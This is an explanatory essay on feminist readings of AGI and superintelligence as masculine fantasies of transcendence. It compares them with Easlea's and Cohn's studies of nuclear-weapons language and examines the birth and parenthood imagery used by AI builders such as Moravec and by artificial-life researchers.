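# Feminist readings of AGI and superintelligence as masculine fantasies of transcendence

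## What do feminist critics mean by calling superintelligence a masculine fantasy?

Feminist scholars of science and technology have long studied how scientists and engineers talk about their inventions. Some now study talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, machines that would match human minds or far exceed them. They find in it a masculine fantasy of transcendence, a wish to rise above the ordinary conditions of human life, such as having a body, depending on other people and dying. The media theorist Joanna Zylinska wrote one of the main statements of this reading, which is modeled on work by Brian Easlea and Carol Cohn on the culture of nuclear weapons. The phrase "masculine fantasy" combines several claims, some much easier to support than others.

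### The machines and the argument for them

AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, but no definition is universally accepted. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*). *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes how the term began in technical papers and has since slipped in meaning. The vagueness matters more now that some builders say AGI already exists. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's model GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither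 man named a definition or a test. On one candidate test, in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software that connected it to the test.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) roughly defines a superintelligent machine as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

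Most arguments that such a machine will come draw on a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it would do that better than people too. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design one better than itself, its successor could do the same, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He added the condition, which Chalmers leaves out when quoting him, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

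Chalmers broke the argument for superintelligence into premises that can be challenged separately. The premises are that there will be AI as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that superintelligence. Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention. He supports the first by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave intelligently.

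A separate argument concerns speed. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and machines as capable as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers says this is physically impossible, but he sees no reason to think human brains work anywhere near the physical limit.

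The singularity is the predicted point at which self-improving AI makes change too fast for people to foresee or follow. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), popularized the word and describes a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Writers use the term loosely. Chalmers distinguishes a weak sense (accelerating technology with unpredictable results), a literal mathematical sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and his preferred sense, Good's intelligence explosion.

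The predicted dates have a poor record. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Chalmers, writing in 2010, expected human-level AI to take more than three decades, which was far too long an estimate if Brockman is right. The idea still has serious defenders, and Thorstad (2024) lists Chalmers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among them.

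Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome bodily limits such as ageing and death. It is older than the current AI industry, and a person can expect superintelligence without wanting to live forever. The two ideas are linked by the hope that a superintelligent machine would overcome these limits, for instance by making it possible to copy a mind from a brain into a computer ("uploading").

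### Why "masculinist" and not "male"

The critics prefer the word "masculinist". Masculinist thinking takes ideals that a culture associates with men, such as mastery, self-sufficiency and detachment, and treats them as the norm for everyone. Both women and men can adopt or reject this way of thinking.

Joanna Zylinska's *The End of Man* is mainly about the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which human activity reshapes the planet. She reports that when the scientific working group on the Anthropocene first met in 2014, one of its 29 members was a woman, but she objects more to "the gendered mode and tenor of this narrative" than to that number. She remarks that she would much rather quote Barack Obama than Sarah Palin on healthcare. Her later essay, *The End of Man, One More Time*, names the target as "a competitive, overachieving, and overreaching masculinity" and includes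 men whom the technology industry has put out of work among the people it harms.

The sociologist Emily Hoyle (2024), in *Imagining Techno-Transcendence*, a doctoral thesis on transhumanism, puts more weight on who holds and produces these visions of the future. She observes that they are mostly white, able-bodied men, and takes this as a sign that "something social is going on". Yet she too denies that such men are born wanting to leave the body. She argues that people make and remake masculinity as they imagine the future together.

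The criticism can also apply to the word "intelligence". *Rebuilding Trust* (2021), a paper on AI risk from the group Queer in AI, describes a common division between "hard" intelligence, meaning logic and rationality, which people tend to code as masculine, and "soft" intelligence, which they tend to code as feminine. Engineers find hard intelligence easier to reproduce in machines, and seeing it there encourages people to treat it as all of intelligence.

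Some evidence for masculinism is very weak. For example, Good wrote of "any man however clever" in 1965, when "any man" was ordinary English for "anyone", so the phrase shows little about him or his argument.

### Two senses of "fantasy"

Scholars of culture often use "fantasy" to mean a wish that organises what people do, whether or not it comes true. In everyday speech, the word means a false belief.

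Cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future technology will revive them, shows the difference. Hoyle reports that Alcor, a cryonics company in Arizona, charges at least $220,000 to preserve a whole body and $80,000 for a head alone. Customers take out life insurance to pay, and the company keeps their remains in giant thermal flasks. People do this now, whether or not anyone is ever revived, so Hoyle dislikes calling transhumanism a "mere idea or fantasy" and speaks instead of "imaginaries", collective pictures of the future that people make real by freezing bodies, founding institutes, giving talks and running for office.

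A fantasy in this second sense may come true, so a critic who shows that a wish drives AI research has not shown that the research will fail. Good's deadline passed with no ultraintelligent machine, but people kept wanting one, raising money for one and building towards it, which is partly why Huang and Brockman had something to announce. Readers who know only the everyday sense will take "masculine fantasy" as an accusation of error, and critics do not always say which sense they mean.

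### Creation, escape and rescue

Critics return to a few motifs, including the creation of life without women. The roboticist Hans Moravec called the intelligent machines of the future "mind children", and Hoyle places the phrase in a long tradition of stories about a "motherless man" who is made by a male creator or makes himself. The phrase alone does not exclude mothers, so her case depends on related ideas, including some transhumanists' hope that a machine will one day give them a second birth.

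Another part of the fantasy is escape from the body. Zylinska writes that people in Silicon Valley have rebranded death as a "technical glitch" that a good enough engineer could repair.

The last theme is the end of the world followed by rescue, as in the Book of Revelation, where the old earth perishes and the redeemed enter a New Jerusalem. Zylinska sees the same plot in proposals to survive planetary crisis by moving to another planet or upgrading humans with AI, and she answers it with what she calls a feminist counterapocalypse. Good's argument involves neither birth nor flight from the body, but he too comes close to this plot. In an extract in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he warns that humanity will survive only if it builds an ultraintelligent machine soon.

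### Four claims about one sentence

Suppose the founder of an AI company tells an audience, "Within ten years the mind we fathered will lift us out of our bodies, just before the old world ends." This invented sentence deliberately combines all the motifs. A critic could make four claims about it, each bolder than the last.

The **imagery claim** is that the founder uses gendered images. Anyone can check this by reading the speech, in which the engineers are fathers and there is no mother. To extend the claim to talk about AI in general, the critic would need a set of speeches not chosen for their metaphors. The critic would also need to compare them with talk in other trades, since people who open restaurants also call them their babies.

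The **function claim** is that the image has an effect, perhaps making employees proud of work that would otherwise frighten them. The evidence for this has to come from the listeners, such as whether staff who hear "the mind we fathered" raise fewer objections than staff who hear "the system we built". Many metaphors go unnoticed, and this one may too. Talk of superintelligence could also have effects unrelated to gender. *The Singularity Prophets*, in Current Affairs, argues that fear of an all-powerful machine lets technology executives shift the blame for present harms onto the machine, while the promise of deliverance makes them heroes. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe. Neither argument depends on the founders being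 men or using gendered language.

The **motive claim** is that the image reveals why the founder builds AI, such as a wish to create life without women or a dread of dying. This would not follow even if the staff did object less. The founder may not have intended the image's effect on its audience, and a publicist may have written the line. Better evidence would be private letters, or sacrifices such as giving up profitable work to pay for research on uploading. Zylinska comes closest to this claim when she says she is after "unspoken anxieties, desires, and fantasies". Unspoken desires are hard to test because a critic can read a denial as confirmation. This is less of a problem for Hoyle, who treats imagining as a shared practice and not as a state of individual minds. Much of her account could stand even if a particular futurist's motives proved ordinary.

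The **truth claim** is that the founder's belief is false or unfounded because of where it came from. Even if the founder signed a confession that terror of death had driven their whole career, superintelligence might still arrive within ten years. The confession would be a good reason to stop taking the founder's word for the date, but it wouldn't affect Chalmers's premises, since none of them is about founders or depends on trusting one. Rejecting his conclusion requires denying a premise, for example by arguing that nobody will ever manage to simulate a brain.

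Feminist critics can dispute the case for superintelligence without appealing to anyone's motives. Chalmers's argument openly assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. If engineers have mistaken one kind of knowing for the whole, as *Rebuilding Trust* suggests, that assumption is doubtful, and so is the idea that mice, people and machines can be ranked on a single scale. This is a fair challenge, but it may not defeat Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. His argument needs a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and such a machine could start the explosion even if it were very bad at everything people call soft.

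## What did Easlea and Cohn find in the language of nuclear weapons?

While working in Brazil in the 1960s, the nuclear physicist Brian Easlea came to see building nuclear weapons as futile. He moved into the history and philosophy of science and studied the European witch-hunts. Easlea thought economic causes, such as witches' competition for patients with a new class of physicians, could not account for the brutality of the killing, and he concluded that ideas about gender and sex had to be part of the explanation. In *Fathering the Unthinkable* (1983), he applied the same reasoning to the nuclear arms race.

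Carol Cohn published her study of nuclear strategists four years later. Easlea had asked what drove men to build the bomb. Cohn used some of his evidence to ask how decent people could plan for its use.

### Easlea on science and masculinity

The ecofeminist philosopher Patsy Hallen sets out Easlea's argument sympathetically in *Making Peace with the Environment*. The argument starts in the seventeenth century, when founders of modern science described nature as a woman and research as a way to conquer her. Francis Bacon called for a "masculine birth of time" and imagined storming nature's castles. Henry More, a fellow of the Royal Society, wanted to "pierce into her very centre". In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Europeans killed tens of thousands of women as witches, and Easlea thought these killings were connected to the wish to conquer nature. He described science as "a kind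 of surrogate sexual activity" through which men could prove their virility without facing real women.

Men needed this proof, he argued, because of an "elusive masculinity", a manhood they never feel sure of and must keep proving. Hallen draws on other theorists to explain this insecurity. Nancy Chodorow argued that where only mothers raise children, boys learn to be men by rejecting their mothers' traits. Mary O'Brien pointed to men's biological distance from birth, which leaves a father unsure that a child is his. On this account, men who play a small part in creating life try to make up for it elsewhere. Easlea's evidence from the bomb project included the telegram that the physicist Edward Teller sent after the first successful hydrogen bomb test in 1952, which read "It's a boy."

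Easlea presented masculinity as one of several causes of the arms race, and a neglected one. Others were blunter, including Diana Russell, who argued in *The Nuclear Mentality* that men commit most violence and would therefore be readier than women to risk nuclear war. She argued that the same factors probably explain both the violence and the readiness to risk war.

Easlea makes a claim about motives, and metaphors are weak evidence for it. The Latin word for nature is feminine, and writers had pictured nature as a woman long before Bacon. Mothers have done most of the child-rearing in many societies that never built an atomic bomb, so this cannot by itself explain why the United States built one in 1945. Even if economic explanations fail, gender is not the only one left. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs, began partly out of fear that Germany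 would build one first, and fear of the Soviet Union helped to keep the work going after the war. Easlea did address the Soviet explanation. He thought the Soviet government treated its own citizens very badly but judged the United States by far the more aggressive power abroad. Readers who disagree with that judgment will have less reason to explain the weapons by masculinity.

Hallen also considers the objection that sexist metaphors don't affect the content of science. She replies, following Easlea, that Newton saw gravity as the direct action of a God who was a father, so ideas about men and women entered his theory. But an atheist can use Newton's law to predict a comet's path just as accurately. Hallen's example shows gender in how Newton interpreted the law but gives no reason to doubt the law itself.

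### Cohn's year among the strategists

In the summer of 1984 Cohn was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, who attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, strategy and arms control. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who move between government, universities and think tanks and devise theories of how to deter or fight a nuclear war. Their calm appalled and fascinated her. When the host university's center on defense technology and arms control offered her a place, she stayed for a year.

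Cohn worked as a participant observer, a researcher who joins the group she is studying. She attended lectures, talked with analysts, interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training, and learned to speak as they did. Her *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes this education in four stages: listening, learning to speak the language, dialogue and terror.

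Cohn called the language "technostrategic", partly because strategic thinking seemed to change whenever the weapons did, and partly because it relied on methods such as game theory and systems analysis, which she regarded as part of technology itself. At first she asked, "How can they think this way?" She liked many of the men, so she could not attribute their thinking to wickedness. As she became fluent, she noticed her own thinking change and began asking how she could think this way herself. From then on she was also studying herself, and she documented her own case more fully than anyone else's.

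Cohn first noticed the euphemisms. A "clean bomb" gets most of its energy from fusion, so it releases more of that energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" destroys a city, and the people killed are called "collateral damage". A "surgically clean" strike would supposedly destroy the enemy's weapons and command centers while harming little else. Cohn cites an estimate by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, that such an attack would immediately kill between 2 million and 20 million people.

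Cohn had expected that she would need to eavesdrop to hear sexual imagery, but the lecturers used it openly. One announced that "to disarm is to get rid of all your stuff". A professor said the new MX missile would go into the silos of the newest Minuteman missiles "because they're in the nicest hole". Some of her other examples are weaker evidence, such as "thrust-to-weight ratio", an ordinary engineering term that also applies to airliners.

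The domestic images puzzled Cohn more, because they did not seem to fit this masculine world. Submariners called the part of the submarine that held the missiles "the Christmas tree farm". A "bus" delivered the warheads, which landed in a "footprint", and the president's annual memorandum on the weapons stockpile was "the shopping list". During a submarine tour, an officer grinned and asked the visitors if they wanted to "pat the missile". Cohn saw sexual possession in the gesture, but also what people do to babies and dogs, and she wrote that when someone pats the missile, "its lethality disappears".

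### Babies, boys and priests

Cohn gives the birth images a section of their own, and most of them come from printed sources.

| Date | Image | Who used it | Where Cohn found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | "Congratulations to the new parents" | Ernest Lawrence, in a telegram to physicists in Chicago | A biography of Lawrence |
| Second World War | "The baby is expected on such and such a day" | A telegram to the physicist Richard Feynman | Feynman's reminiscences |
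| Before the first test | Hope that the baby would be a boy and not a girl | Scientists on the bomb project | Robert Jungk's history of the project |
| July 1945 | The "little boy" is "as husky as his big brother" | A cable to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war | An official history of the Atomic Energy Commission |
| July 1945 | "Babies satisfactorily born" | Stimson, in a note to Winston Churchill | Churchill's history of the war |
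| 1952 | "It's a boy" | Teller, in a telegram to Los Alamos | Easlea's book |
| Mid-1980s | "We'll do the motherhood role" | An officer at US Space Command | A briefing she attended |

She adds that people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, called it "Oppenheimer's baby" after their director, and that the hydrogen bomb was later called "Teller's baby". People who wanted to belittle Teller said he was only its mother. They said the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had fathered the bomb by supplying the idea, and Teller had "carried" it. The insult works only if carrying a child counts for less than fathering one. The hope for a boy ranked the sexes the same way, since a "girl" meant a dud. The Space Command officer also used "motherhood" for the humbler jobs of tracking and maintenance. These examples support the imagery claim well, because the speakers ranked male above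 female.

Cohn's argument is weaker when she turns to the names of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, "Little Boy" and "Fat Man". She says the birth imagery finally makes them intelligible, as the scientists' male offspring, but none of the other accounts cited here involves a birth. In an account quoted in SlashFilm's *The Surprising Way The Maltese Falcon Influenced World War II*, the physicist Robert Serber, who chose names at Los Alamos, said he called a long, narrow design Thin Man, after Dashiell Hammett's detective novel, and a round one Fat Man, after Sydney Greenstreet's role in the film of *The Maltese Falcon*. The Air Force named Thin Man's shorter replacement Little Boy by comparison with it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History credits Serber with all three names and says he based them on the bombs' shapes. Ali and Carr (2022), in *The Gadget and A Gadget*,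 repeat a legend that Fat Man and Thin Man were Churchill and Roosevelt, but they too think Little Boy probably got its name from its size.

The attribution of the cable to Stimson also needs correcting. Cohn attributes it to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, but the telegram in the *Department of the Army Files* shows that George Harrison, acting chairman of a committee on atomic policy, sent it. The State Department's *Use of atomic weapons in the war against Japan* dates it to 17 July 1945 and lists a separate report by Groves from the following day.

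The message was top secret, and its family chatter was a code. Harrison wrote that the light in the boy's eyes was visible as far as Highhold, Stimson's house on Long Island, and that he could have heard the screams from his own farm in Virginia. Stimson could work out from these distances how powerful the explosion had been. Harrison therefore had a reason to write about a baby that had nothing to do with envying mothers, though he could have written about the weather or a horse race instead of a healthy son.

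Cohn also collects images of a world being created. The journalist William Laurence described the noise of the first atomic test as "the first cry of a new-born world". A retired general said nuclear war would involve "a big bang, like the start of the universe". He may have meant only that it would be quick, since Cohn explains in a footnote that he was contrasting a sudden strike with the slow attrition of the Second World War.

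Cohn thought religious imagery was the last thing one would expect from men who prided themselves on being rational. The first atomic bomb test was called Trinity. One witness felt he was standing at "the first day of creation", and J. Robert Oppenheimer thought of Krishna's words in the *Bhagavad Gita*, "I am become Death". The makers of nuclear doctrine called themselves "the nuclear priesthood". Cohn reports that they sometimes escaped a difficult question by saying, "Now you're talking about matters of theology", in *Slick 'ems, Glick 'ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, a shorter version of her study for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She took the word "priesthood" as a tacit admission that strategists create dogma. It may equally have been a joke by people who knew that nobody could test their theories without a war.

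### How the jargon changed her

Cohn mainly argues that this way of talking makes it possible to plan calmly for nuclear war. She traces the effect through several steps, using herself as the example.

Abstract words keep burnt bodies out of the conversation. Nearly everyone Cohn observed, "hawks or doves, men or women", also enjoyed the jargon. Submarine-launched cruise missiles were called "slick'ems" and ground-launched ones "glick'ems". The plane from which the president would command a nuclear war was called "Kneecap", and laughing at this implausible plan made it easier to go on discussing it.

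Fluency gave Cohn a feeling of control, and the more she used the language, the less nuclear war frightened her. She suggests that her attention had gone into decoding acronyms. The language had also moved her from the position of a victim of nuclear weapons to that of a user. To show the difference, she compares Hisako Matsubara's description, based on survivors' memories, of "black, hairless, faceless" figures coming out of the dust after an atomic explosion with a general's account of a "nuclear environment" with "brute force damage to systems". The comparison is a little unfair, since the general was talking about communications equipment, but she is right that nobody could describe Matsubara's figures in his vocabulary.

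In the dialogue stage, Cohn tried asking her questions in plain English. The men treated her as ignorant or simpleminded, however well informed her questions were. When she used terms like "escalation dominance" and "preemptive strikes", they talked to her at length. She could not say "peace" without sounding like a soft-headed activist. The closest expert term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons.

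Cohn came to think that weapons had replaced people as the reference point of the whole system. Her best example is a passage by the columnist Charles Krauthammer about an arms control scheme that would allow only one warhead per missile. Destroying a missile in its silo takes roughly two warheads. Suppose each side has 100 missiles. An attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 and has none left, while the victim still has 50. Krauthammer concludes that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". If each missile carries ten warheads, an attacker can destroy all 100 enemy missiles by firing 20 of its own and keep the other 80. Strategists therefore say that such missiles create an incentive to strike first.

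The arithmetic is correct. But in the first case a hundred nuclear explosions have just devastated one country and left the other untouched, and the untouched country is "worse off" only if missiles are all that counts. A strategist could answer that the calculation is meant to find arrangements in which nobody fires, and that it protects people whether or not it includes them. This answer is good as far as it goes, but Cohn objects that the calculation leaves out leaders' political and military reasons for going to war, and that experts dismiss questions about those reasons, or about the dead, as outside their field.

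In the terror stage of her account, Cohn found that she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. Once she got excited about a new strategic argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, then realized that she had stopped thinking about the moral argument. She was arguing for restraint at the time, so the language could affect people who opposed the arms race as well as those who supported it. But it may not have hidden reality from everyone. She cites interviews by Steven Kull in which some strategists seemed to know that their models did not match the real world, and said they kept using them because other people believed in them.

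Cohn is less clear about how the language affects policy. Early on she writes that it "both reflects and shapes" the American nuclear project. By the end she suspects that it is mostly an "ideological curtain" that hides the actual reasons for decisions and makes the decisions look legitimate afterwards. If so, critics who learn the jargon to influence policy may gain little, because decisions depend on something else. She doesn't say what that is, and leaves open which people and institutions are responsible for the continual building of new weapons.

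### Why she would not read minds

Helen Caldicott, a physician and anti-nuclear campaigner, had popularized the phrase "missile envy" for the idea that phallic rivalry drives the arms race. Cohn found this explanation "uncomfortably reductionist" before she began, and she still did not accept it after hearing lecturers talk about holes and penetration. She wrote that "individual motivations cannot necessarily be read directly from imagery", since the images come from the wider culture and not from the men who repeat them. In the Bulletin version she went further, saying that the work can contradict the men's "genuine motives for doing it", which often included concern for human beings.

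Easlea treats Teller's telegram, "It's a boy," as a symptom of men's insecurity about their part in creating life. Cohn asks what such a message does for the people who send and read it, and suggests that it lets them experience an act of destruction as an act of creation. An advantage of her approach is that it could hold even if Teller was secure in his masculinity and meant the telegram as a joke.

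Cohn does not always follow her own warning against claims about motive. She writes that the birth images "suggest men's desire to appropriate from women the power of giving life", which is close to Easlea's thesis, and she cites him in support. She also finds "currents of homoerotic excitement" beneath the experts' cool manner. Critics can cite these passages to support a claim about motive, but only if they ignore her warning.

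Cohn bases her case against "limited nuclear war" on the theory's assumptions, not on the way strategists talk. The theory requires that leaders know exactly which weapons hit them, that communications survive, and that no desperate commander fires without orders. Her objections to these assumptions would still be good if a woman had invented the theory and described it in neutral language. Cohn does use the strategists' imagery to attack the experts' claim to be uniquely objective. An excited strategist can still be right about deterrence, but the attack is fair against people who dismiss their opponents as emotional.

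### How well the evidence holds up

Cohn's study covers one unnamed center and has no comparison group. Her fear might have faded because of the jargon, or because people get used to any frightening subject they discuss every day. She also mentions comfortable rooms, a large honorarium and lecturers who dropped remarks like "and then Henry said", meaning Henry Kissinger. Joining an elite could have calmed her as much as learning its vocabulary. A researcher could begin to separate these causes by following disarmament campaigners who discuss nuclear war just as often but in plain words.

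Hugh Gusterson's study of weapons scientists supports part of Cohn's account but suggests a different explanation for how people could do this work calmly. According to MIT News, the anthropologist moved to Livermore, California, in 1987 to study the scientists at its weapons laboratory. He reports in *Nuclear Rites* that many were Christians deeply convinced that their work was moral, and some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Cohn's center was therefore not the only place where decent people worked on nuclear weapons. But in an interview in Guernica, Gusterson says most of the Christians were quite sure the weapons would never be used. Someone who believes that can design a warhead calmly without euphemism. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton regarded this belief as a form of denial, which would bring the explanation closer to Cohn's.

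Images of the bomb as a living thing also appear elsewhere, but they vary. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes Joseph Masco's later study of Los Alamos, where scientists said that ageing weapons had "birth defects", needed "care and feeding" and went "to the hospital". These scientists sound more like nurses than fathers. According to OUPblog, cartoonists and journalists in Egypt after 1945 often drew the atomic bomb as an egg, which suggests birth but not a father, and some wrongly reported that the bomb was the size of an egg.

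The birth images are the part of Cohn's study most relevant to whether AI builders talk about their work in the same way, but they are also where she had the least evidence of how the language affected the people who used it. She described in detail how the jargon changed her own thinking. For the birth images, she relied mostly on printed anecdotes from physicists and officials she never met, which she gathered because they contained such images. These anecdotes don't show that the phrase "Oppenheimer's baby" made anyone at Los Alamos feel better about the bomb, or how often people there used other metaphors.

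In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025), the political scientist Colleen Larkin recalls first reading Cohn in a nuclear politics class at Wellesley, a women's college, where the students learned the language entirely among women. She took Cohn's warning partly as a dare. Years later, as a nuclear scholar, she caught herself feeling frustrated with newcomers, including women, who recoiled from the jargon. This is one person's memory, but it fits Cohn's observation that women learn the language as readily as men. It also suggests that the language can numb people even when they learn it without men present. A defender of Cohn can reply that the students were learning a language men had already made, and that Cohn was criticizing the language more than its speakers.

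The fact that women worked on the bomb project does not refute feminist critics. Broadhead (2009) objects to a book celebrating the women of the Manhattan Project because praising them can mean accepting the project itself as legitimate. She prefers to honor the scientists, men and women, who refused to take part.

### A classic at the edge of its field

Larkin reports that scholars of nuclear politics still love Cohn's article, put it on their reading lists and rave about how students respond to it. She credits it with helping to make the language of strategy a respectable subject of study. Yet American scholars tend to treat such work as marginal, and leading international relations journals publish few articles like it. Popular accounts can also oversimplify it. A 2018 New Statesman article presents Cohn as a historian of phallic metaphor, alongside another writer's remarks on the shape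 of missiles, though Cohn was more interested in how the images worked.

In *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists*, Rofer, who worked as a chemist at Los Alamos for 35 years, agrees that people cite Cohn far more than they use her methods. Rofer thinks fear of ridicule is one reason, and draws on a chapter Cohn published in 1993. In it, a physicist notices that his colleagues are talking about "only" 30 million deaths. He says so, and they shame him for it. Cohn took part in a war game in which others called her a wimp because her team refused to use its nuclear weapons. The mechanism in these stories is more direct than metaphor, since people shame or insult those who speak in a way they consider unmanly.

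Rofer also argues that presidents have hidden acts of nuclear restraint because opponents could portray a president who showed restraint as weak or feminine. John F. Kennedy, for example, agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey to end the Cuban Missile Crisis but kept the agreement secret from the public. A president might also hide a concession to reassure allies or win an election, so this example alone doesn't show that gender was the reason.

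Feminist ideas may have had more influence on opponents of nuclear weapons. In *Notes on Nuclear Weapons* (2022), the disarmament campaigner Ray Acheson writes that the people behind the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons learned from feminist, queer and Indigenous struggles, "consciously or not". This claim is hard to check because it includes unconscious influence.

Larkin has grown more sympathetic to the people Cohn studied. Most people in the nuclear field want to prevent nuclear war, she writes, and every field has its own jargon. The jargon also hasn't removed moral feeling altogether. The closest she has seen nuclear professionals come to a fistfight was over civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear exchange. She still thinks the language can distort judgment, but her questions for future research include how it affects decisions and whether it makes leaders more willing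 to use nuclear weapons.

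## Do AI builders describe their work as giving birth?

Most of the well-known comparisons of AI to a child are about raising the child or being outlived by it, and few are about giving birth. In 1950, before the field of AI had a name, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that engineers might build something like a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. Later builders added talk of heirs and successors, and some critics see in such talk the envy of mothers that Easlea saw in the bomb-makers' telegrams.

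### Mind children

Hans Moravec titled his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In extracts on organism.earth (*All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*), he writes that the machines of his day still needed "the parental care and hovering attention of any newborn". He predicted that within a century they would grow up to be as complex as people, and then become more complex still. He pictured a later world in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

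These family words are part of an argument about inheritance. People pass on culture as well as genes, and they now store much of that culture in libraries and computers. Moravec expected machines to do more and more of the work of maintaining it. Once machines could repair, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture would no longer need human bodies, and human DNA would be "out of a job". The machines would be heirs in a fairly literal sense, since they would inherit human culture, though not human genes.

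None of this is obviously masculine. Moravec writes of "parental" care, and the extracts mention neither a father nor a mother. The publisher's description of the 1992 French edition of Moravec's *Mind Children* mentions humanity as a whole giving birth, but the publisher rather than Moravec may have chosen the phrase.

The image may still affect readers. Most parents expect and want their children to outlive them, so someone who accepts that machines are our children may find it easier to accept that they will replace us. Moravec describes the human race as "swept away" and insists that this is "not oblivion".

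Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, feared a similar effect from Marvin Minsky's metaphor of the brain as a "meat machine". In an interview in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he told Pörksen that such language destroys reverence for human beings and makes their possible end "seemingly bearable". Pörksen objected that nobody is helpless before a metaphor. Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, answered by recalling the cheering crowds there. His example shows that people can surrender their judgment, but it doesn't show that metaphors caused them to.

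More recent builders have also spoken of machines succeeding humans. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. His sentence uses an engineering term, "design", and does not mention pregnancy. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a machine by trial, error and reward), said in a 2025 interview that people could choose to regard such machines as their offspring and be proud of them, or to regard them as alien and be horrified.

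The image of birth has no bearing on whether the machines will arrive. Moravec based his forecasts on arithmetic, which he explained in *Rise of the Robots* (1999). Circuits in the retina monitor about a million small regions of an image and make about ten detections a second in each, or 10 million in all. From his work on robot vision, he estimated that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as those circuits, so matching it would take about 75 trillion instructions a second, which he rounded up to 100 trillion.

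A skeptic can reply that the rest of the brain may not work like a retina, or that a fast computer is useless without the right software. Moravec ends by predicting that "our artificial progeny" will have discovered most of what science knows in 2050, but this prediction supports neither the calculation nor the objections to it.

### How unusual is this talk?

Moravec calls machines the offspring of people only in that closing sentence of the article. Elsewhere he compares robots and computers with insects, a goldfish, a guppy, lizards, mice and monkeys, so a critic who quoted only the ending would give a poor idea of his imagery.

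Family words are also common where nobody suspects a fantasy. People call a clever idea a "brainchild". When one program starts another, programmers call the first the "parent process" and the second the "child process". Journalists call Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, the "godfather of AI", and Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, its "godmother".

Women who build AI use parental imagery too, sometimes as part of the design. Techgnosis' *Mind and Philosophy* describes how Cynthia Breazeal gave her robot Kismet an appearance meant to trigger the human impulse to nurture young mammals. She hoped that both men and women would feel like "proud mamas and dadas" and play the slow, repetitive games that help small children understand the world, so that the robot could learn from them.

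The critics rely on examples. A fair count of builders' comparisons would include those to guppies as well as children, and would record whether men compare machines to children more often than women do. If women did so just as often, men's envy of mothers would be a poor explanation.

### The male seed

The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich tried to show that the gendering goes deeper than a few family words. In the mid-1990s he did fieldwork at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico among researchers in artificial life, who write programs that copy themselves and evolve. According to its publisher, University of California Press, his 1998 book *Silicon Second Nature* found that these scientists tend to see themselves as "masculine gods of their cyberspace creations".

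Helmreich's main example is Tierra, a program by the biologist Tom Ray. A user starts it by typing the word "tierra", Spanish for "earth". The computer's memory then holds a single program, which Ray called the "ancestor" and described as a seed. The ancestor copies itself with occasional changes, the copies do the same, and Ray regarded the resulting populations as new forms of life.

Helmreich interprets the word "seed" using the work of the anthropologist Carol Delaney, who argued that in Jewish and Christian stories of procreation, the man plants a seed and the woman is the soil. The seed makes the child what it is, while the soil only feeds it. Delaney called this view "monogenetic" because it gives life a single, male source. Aristotle similarly wrote that the male supplies the form of the offspring and the female the matter. In Genesis, God creates alone, by speaking. Helmreich sees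 the same pattern in Tierra, where a programmer types a word, puts a seed into passive memory and creates life alone.

The old theory is biologically wrong, since a mother supplies about half of a child's genes as well as the womb. A plant's seed also usually has two parents, so a programmer who took the word "seed" from gardening would not be leaving the mother out.

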